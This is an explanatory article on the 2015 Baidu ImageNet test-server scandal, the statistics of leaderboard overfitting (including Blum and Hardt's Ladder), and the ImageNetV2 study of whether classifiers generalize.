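Greedy Soups made 14 mistakes and the person made 26. Even if they had no mistakes in common, chance would typically produce a gap of only about six photographs, so this is fairly good evidence that the network was better overall. ViT-3B's lead of four photographs is too small to be good evidence that it was better too. On objects, the person beat Greedy Soups by 0.2 percentage points, which is one photograph out of about 590. Nearly all of Greedy Soups' advantage came from animals and other organisms, where Karpathy had also made most of his identification errors eight years before.

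The panel rechecked the networks' mistakes but not the person's, which may have favoured the networks slightly. The reviewers judged about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes to be "major", meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, as when the network labelled dough as a jigsaw puzzle. A network can therefore make fewer mistakes than a trained person and still make some that the person would not.

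Since 2022, the best networks have been at least as accurate overall on ImageNet as the best trained person. A further lead is hard to measure because faulty labels make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) tested 36 networks on ImageNetV2 photographs that many other networks had got wrong. Their accuracy was 23% on the whole selection, but 45% on the photographs that checkers had confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

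## What the test-server records show about Baidu

On 19 May 2015, the ImageNet organisers told researchers that one group had got around the limit of two test-server submissions a week by creating multiple accounts (ImageNet, 2015). They did not name the group until 2 June, when they identified it as a team from Baidu and published the numbers.

ImageNet (2015) reported that Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit allowed about 48 over that period. In five days in March, the team made more than 40 submissions, which would have taken 20 weeks at the permitted rate.

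The result in question was the 4.58% top-5 error that Wu and colleagues reported for Deep Image in May, the lowest published at the time. They averaged six networks to get it, the best of which had an error of 5.40% by itself.

The organisers noticed the irregular submissions on 14 May and told the paper's authors on 17 May. On 22 May, after consulting senior researchers, they told the authors that the scores were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked them not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. The organisers were also concerned about any new entry from Baidu.

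### Whether Baidu was "disqualified"

Baidu's 4.58% was a score from the test server. There was no contest in May 2015, so the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* was wrong to describe a cancelled victory. It also reported a one-year ban, but the organisers' sanction was a request. The news agency AFP's *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) more accurately described a request to take a year-long "time-out". In practice, the request kept Baidu out of the 2015 contest, because entries closed in November.

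The BBC article also swaps the two scores that Baidu had beaten, attributing Microsoft's reported 4.94% to Google.

### Baidu's inquiry and Ren Wu's denial

The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised in a message that the organisers published with their June announcement. He called the extra submissions a "mistake" and said there were about 200 over the life of the project. Wu and colleagues later withdrew the paper, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

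Baidu announced on 11 June that it had dismissed a team leader after its own inquiry found that he had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to CIO's *Baidu fires researcher involved in AI contest flap* (2015). Baidu's statement did not name him, but VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* confirmed that he was Wu.

Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's research, gave more detail in a letter to staff, according to a copy posted on a web forum. He wrote that some of the engineers had heard rumours that other organisations used multiple accounts and assumed they could do the same. They specialised in computer systems, not image recognition, and did not understand why overfitting mattered. Ng also acknowledged "some ambiguity about the application of the ImageNet rules" but did not accept it as an excuse.

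Wu denied breaking any rule. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, he pointed to the notice on the submission page: "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week." He took "you" to mean each person. His paper had five authors, so by his calculation the team could have made about 260 submissions. He said his managers had asked for the public apology, and that the team's only mistake was twice exceeding ten submissions in a week.

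The notice could be read Wu's way, but his defence has two weaknesses. More than 40 submissions in five days exceeded even the ten a week his reading would allow, as he partly admitted. Five people with their own allowances would also have needed only five accounts, not 30. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post about the affair, adds that a limit per person would reward teams for recruiting more members, and that no other team seems to have read the rule that way.

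The team's intent is less clear. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2015) found Wu's explanation plausible. He distinguished between checking the test scores too often in order to learn about a model and doing so in order to game the competition. Both would break the limit, but only the second would be an attempt to deceive.

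### Picking the luckiest of many scores

The organisers said the extra submissions could have helped Baidu in two ways, one of which was by letting it report the luckiest score among many very similar systems.

It is possible to estimate how much this is worth. For a system with an error of 4.6% on 100,000 test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.046\times0.954}{100{,}000}}\approx0.00066$$

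or 0.066 percentage points. Suppose that a team submits 200 systems that are equally good and whose mistakes are unrelated. Their scores will still vary by chance, and the best of 200 such scores is typically about 2.75 standard errors better than the average. The team would report an error about 0.18 points lower than its systems deserve.

| Number of systems submitted | Typical gain from reporting the best |
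|---|---|
| 5 (the limit in the contest) | 0.08 points |
| 48 (the server limit over the period) | 0.15 points |
| 200 (Baidu's minimum) | 0.18 points |

The real gain was probably smaller. Networks built by one team tend to fail on the same photographs, so their scores differ less. If any two of the 200 systems shared three-quarters of their mistakes, the gain would fall to about 0.09 points. Baidu's systems also differed in quality. According to AIwire, the company had earlier announced an error of 5.98%, so many of the submissions probably had no chance of being the best.

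Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, or 240 photographs. Choosing the luckiest of many scores is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, and it cannot explain the fall in Baidu's error rate from 5.98% to 4.58%. But if that choice gained Baidu 0.18 points, its lead would otherwise have been only 0.06, which is smaller than the standard error of either company's score. Google may also have chosen the best of several scores. Baidu's 4.58% is thus weak evidence that its system was better than Google's.

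A team that kept to two submissions a week could already have gained about 0.15 percentage points by luck, and Baidu's other 152 submissions would have added only about 0.03, so the calculation also doesn't show that breaking the limit put Baidu ahead. A gain of 0.15 points is 150 photographs, far more than the 14 that separated Microsoft from Google in December.

The same problem came up ten years later on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI chatbots by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site let some companies do this and publish only their best result, whereas ImageNet's organisers had tried to prevent it. The researchers, several of whom worked for the competing developer Cohere, also entered two identical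 copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them.

### Using test scores to guide research

The organisers were also concerned that a team could choose its methods according to the test scores. For example, engineers might try a new way of cropping photographs, keep it because the server score improves slightly, then try another change and submit again. Some of the changes they keep will be real improvements, but others will only suit these particular photographs. They build the next system on both kinds, so the accidental gains can add up.

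*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how large the effect can be with an attack that requires no skill at image recognition. The attacker submits many lists of random answers to a test of yes-or-no questions. About half of the lists score slightly above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those lists and answers each question by majority vote among them, which combines their small advantages into a higher score.

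For example, with 200 random lists and a test of 4,000 questions, the size that Blum and Hardt used, the luckiest list would typically score about 52%. The majority vote would score about 55%, but it would get only 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned only some of the answers to this test.

The gain from picking the best of $k$ systems chosen in advance grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log k}$, while the gain from this attack grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 48 submissions to 200 raises the first gain by about 17% but doubles the second. Baidu's extra submissions could therefore have mattered much more if the team used the scores to design its next systems.

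These formulas do not give the size of Baidu's advantage, because the attack is a worst case and there is no evidence that Baidu's team did anything like it. Ordinary competitors may gain very little. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle had scored the teams on one part of the test data during the contest and kept the rest for the final ranking. Overfitting would have made the leading entries do worse on the data kept for the final ranking. They did slightly better on it, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

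With their June announcement, the organisers published a graph of the Baidu team's submissions and another of everyone else's. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* describes Baidu's scores as scattered at first, then forming three clusters late in the period, one of them ending in the 4.58% result. It concludes that the team deliberately tuned its settings to the test images.

Such tuning would produce clusters of similar scores, but so would checking small, sensible changes to a nearly finished system. A graph of scores cannot show what the engineers changed or why. Lawrence suggested analysing the full set of submissions to test Wu's explanation, and urged Baidu to publish any further findings from its inquiry. The organisers wrote that they could not help any team interpret or review its results because they had to stay neutral.

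### Limiting what a team can learn

Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) reported that Matthew Zeiler, head of Clarifai, the company that won the 2013 contest, said cases like Baidu's were the reason for keeping the test set on a server with limited access. A limit on submissions slows this kind of learning but does not stop it.

Blum and Hardt proposed a different safeguard, the Ladder. The server gives a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The team learns nothing from small changes that could be due to luck, and the error in the best published score grows only slowly, even after a very large number of submissions.

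However, if the server keeps a separate record for each team, the method works only when each team has one account. A team with 30 accounts could start with a fresh record on each and compare the results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that rule, guarding against 30 accounts could take 30 times as many test images. Baidu's use of multiple accounts would have weakened this safeguard as well as the weekly limit.

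### Whether the whole field had overfitted

Like Baidu's team, other researchers chose methods by their scores on images they had already tested on. They could compare designs on the validation images as often as they liked. If this had inflated everyone's scores, much of the progress since 2012 might not carry over to new photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building ImageNetV2, the newer set that the later study of five human labellers also used. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to check them with nearly the same instructions. They then chose 10,000 images that workers had accepted about as often as the originals, and used them to test networks from the previous several years.

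| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |

Although accuracy dropped on the new images, the order of the networks hardly changed. Later networks tended to lose slightly less than earlier ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If more years of tuning on the original images had led to more overfitting, the later networks should have lost the most.

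Recht and colleagues thought that the new photographs were harder, and a second experiment supports this. They made another version of the test from the photographs that the largest share of workers had accepted. Both versions used correctly labelled images from the same pool, but the networks scored about two points higher on this easier version than on the original images. A small change in how researchers select photographs can therefore change accuracy by more than the whole drop.

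Blum and Hardt had suggested that repeated testing may do little damage if researchers adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the previous best, because they are then in effect following the Ladder. Recht and colleagues raised another possibility, that the networks people train are too similar for any of them to fit the test images especially well.

The study is good evidence that the large improvements from AlexNet to ResNet and beyond were real. As Recht and colleagues acknowledged, it does not rule out overfitting that raised every network's score by about the same amount. They also rebuilt the public validation set, not the secret test set on the server. Repeated use had probably compromised the test set less, because of the weekly limit on submissions.

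The new test set is too imprecise to settle the dispute over Baidu. With 10,000 images, each score has a margin of error of nearly one percentage point, about four times Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. Although the ranking can be reliable across years of progress, networks with nearly equal scores did change places, as the last two rows of the table show.
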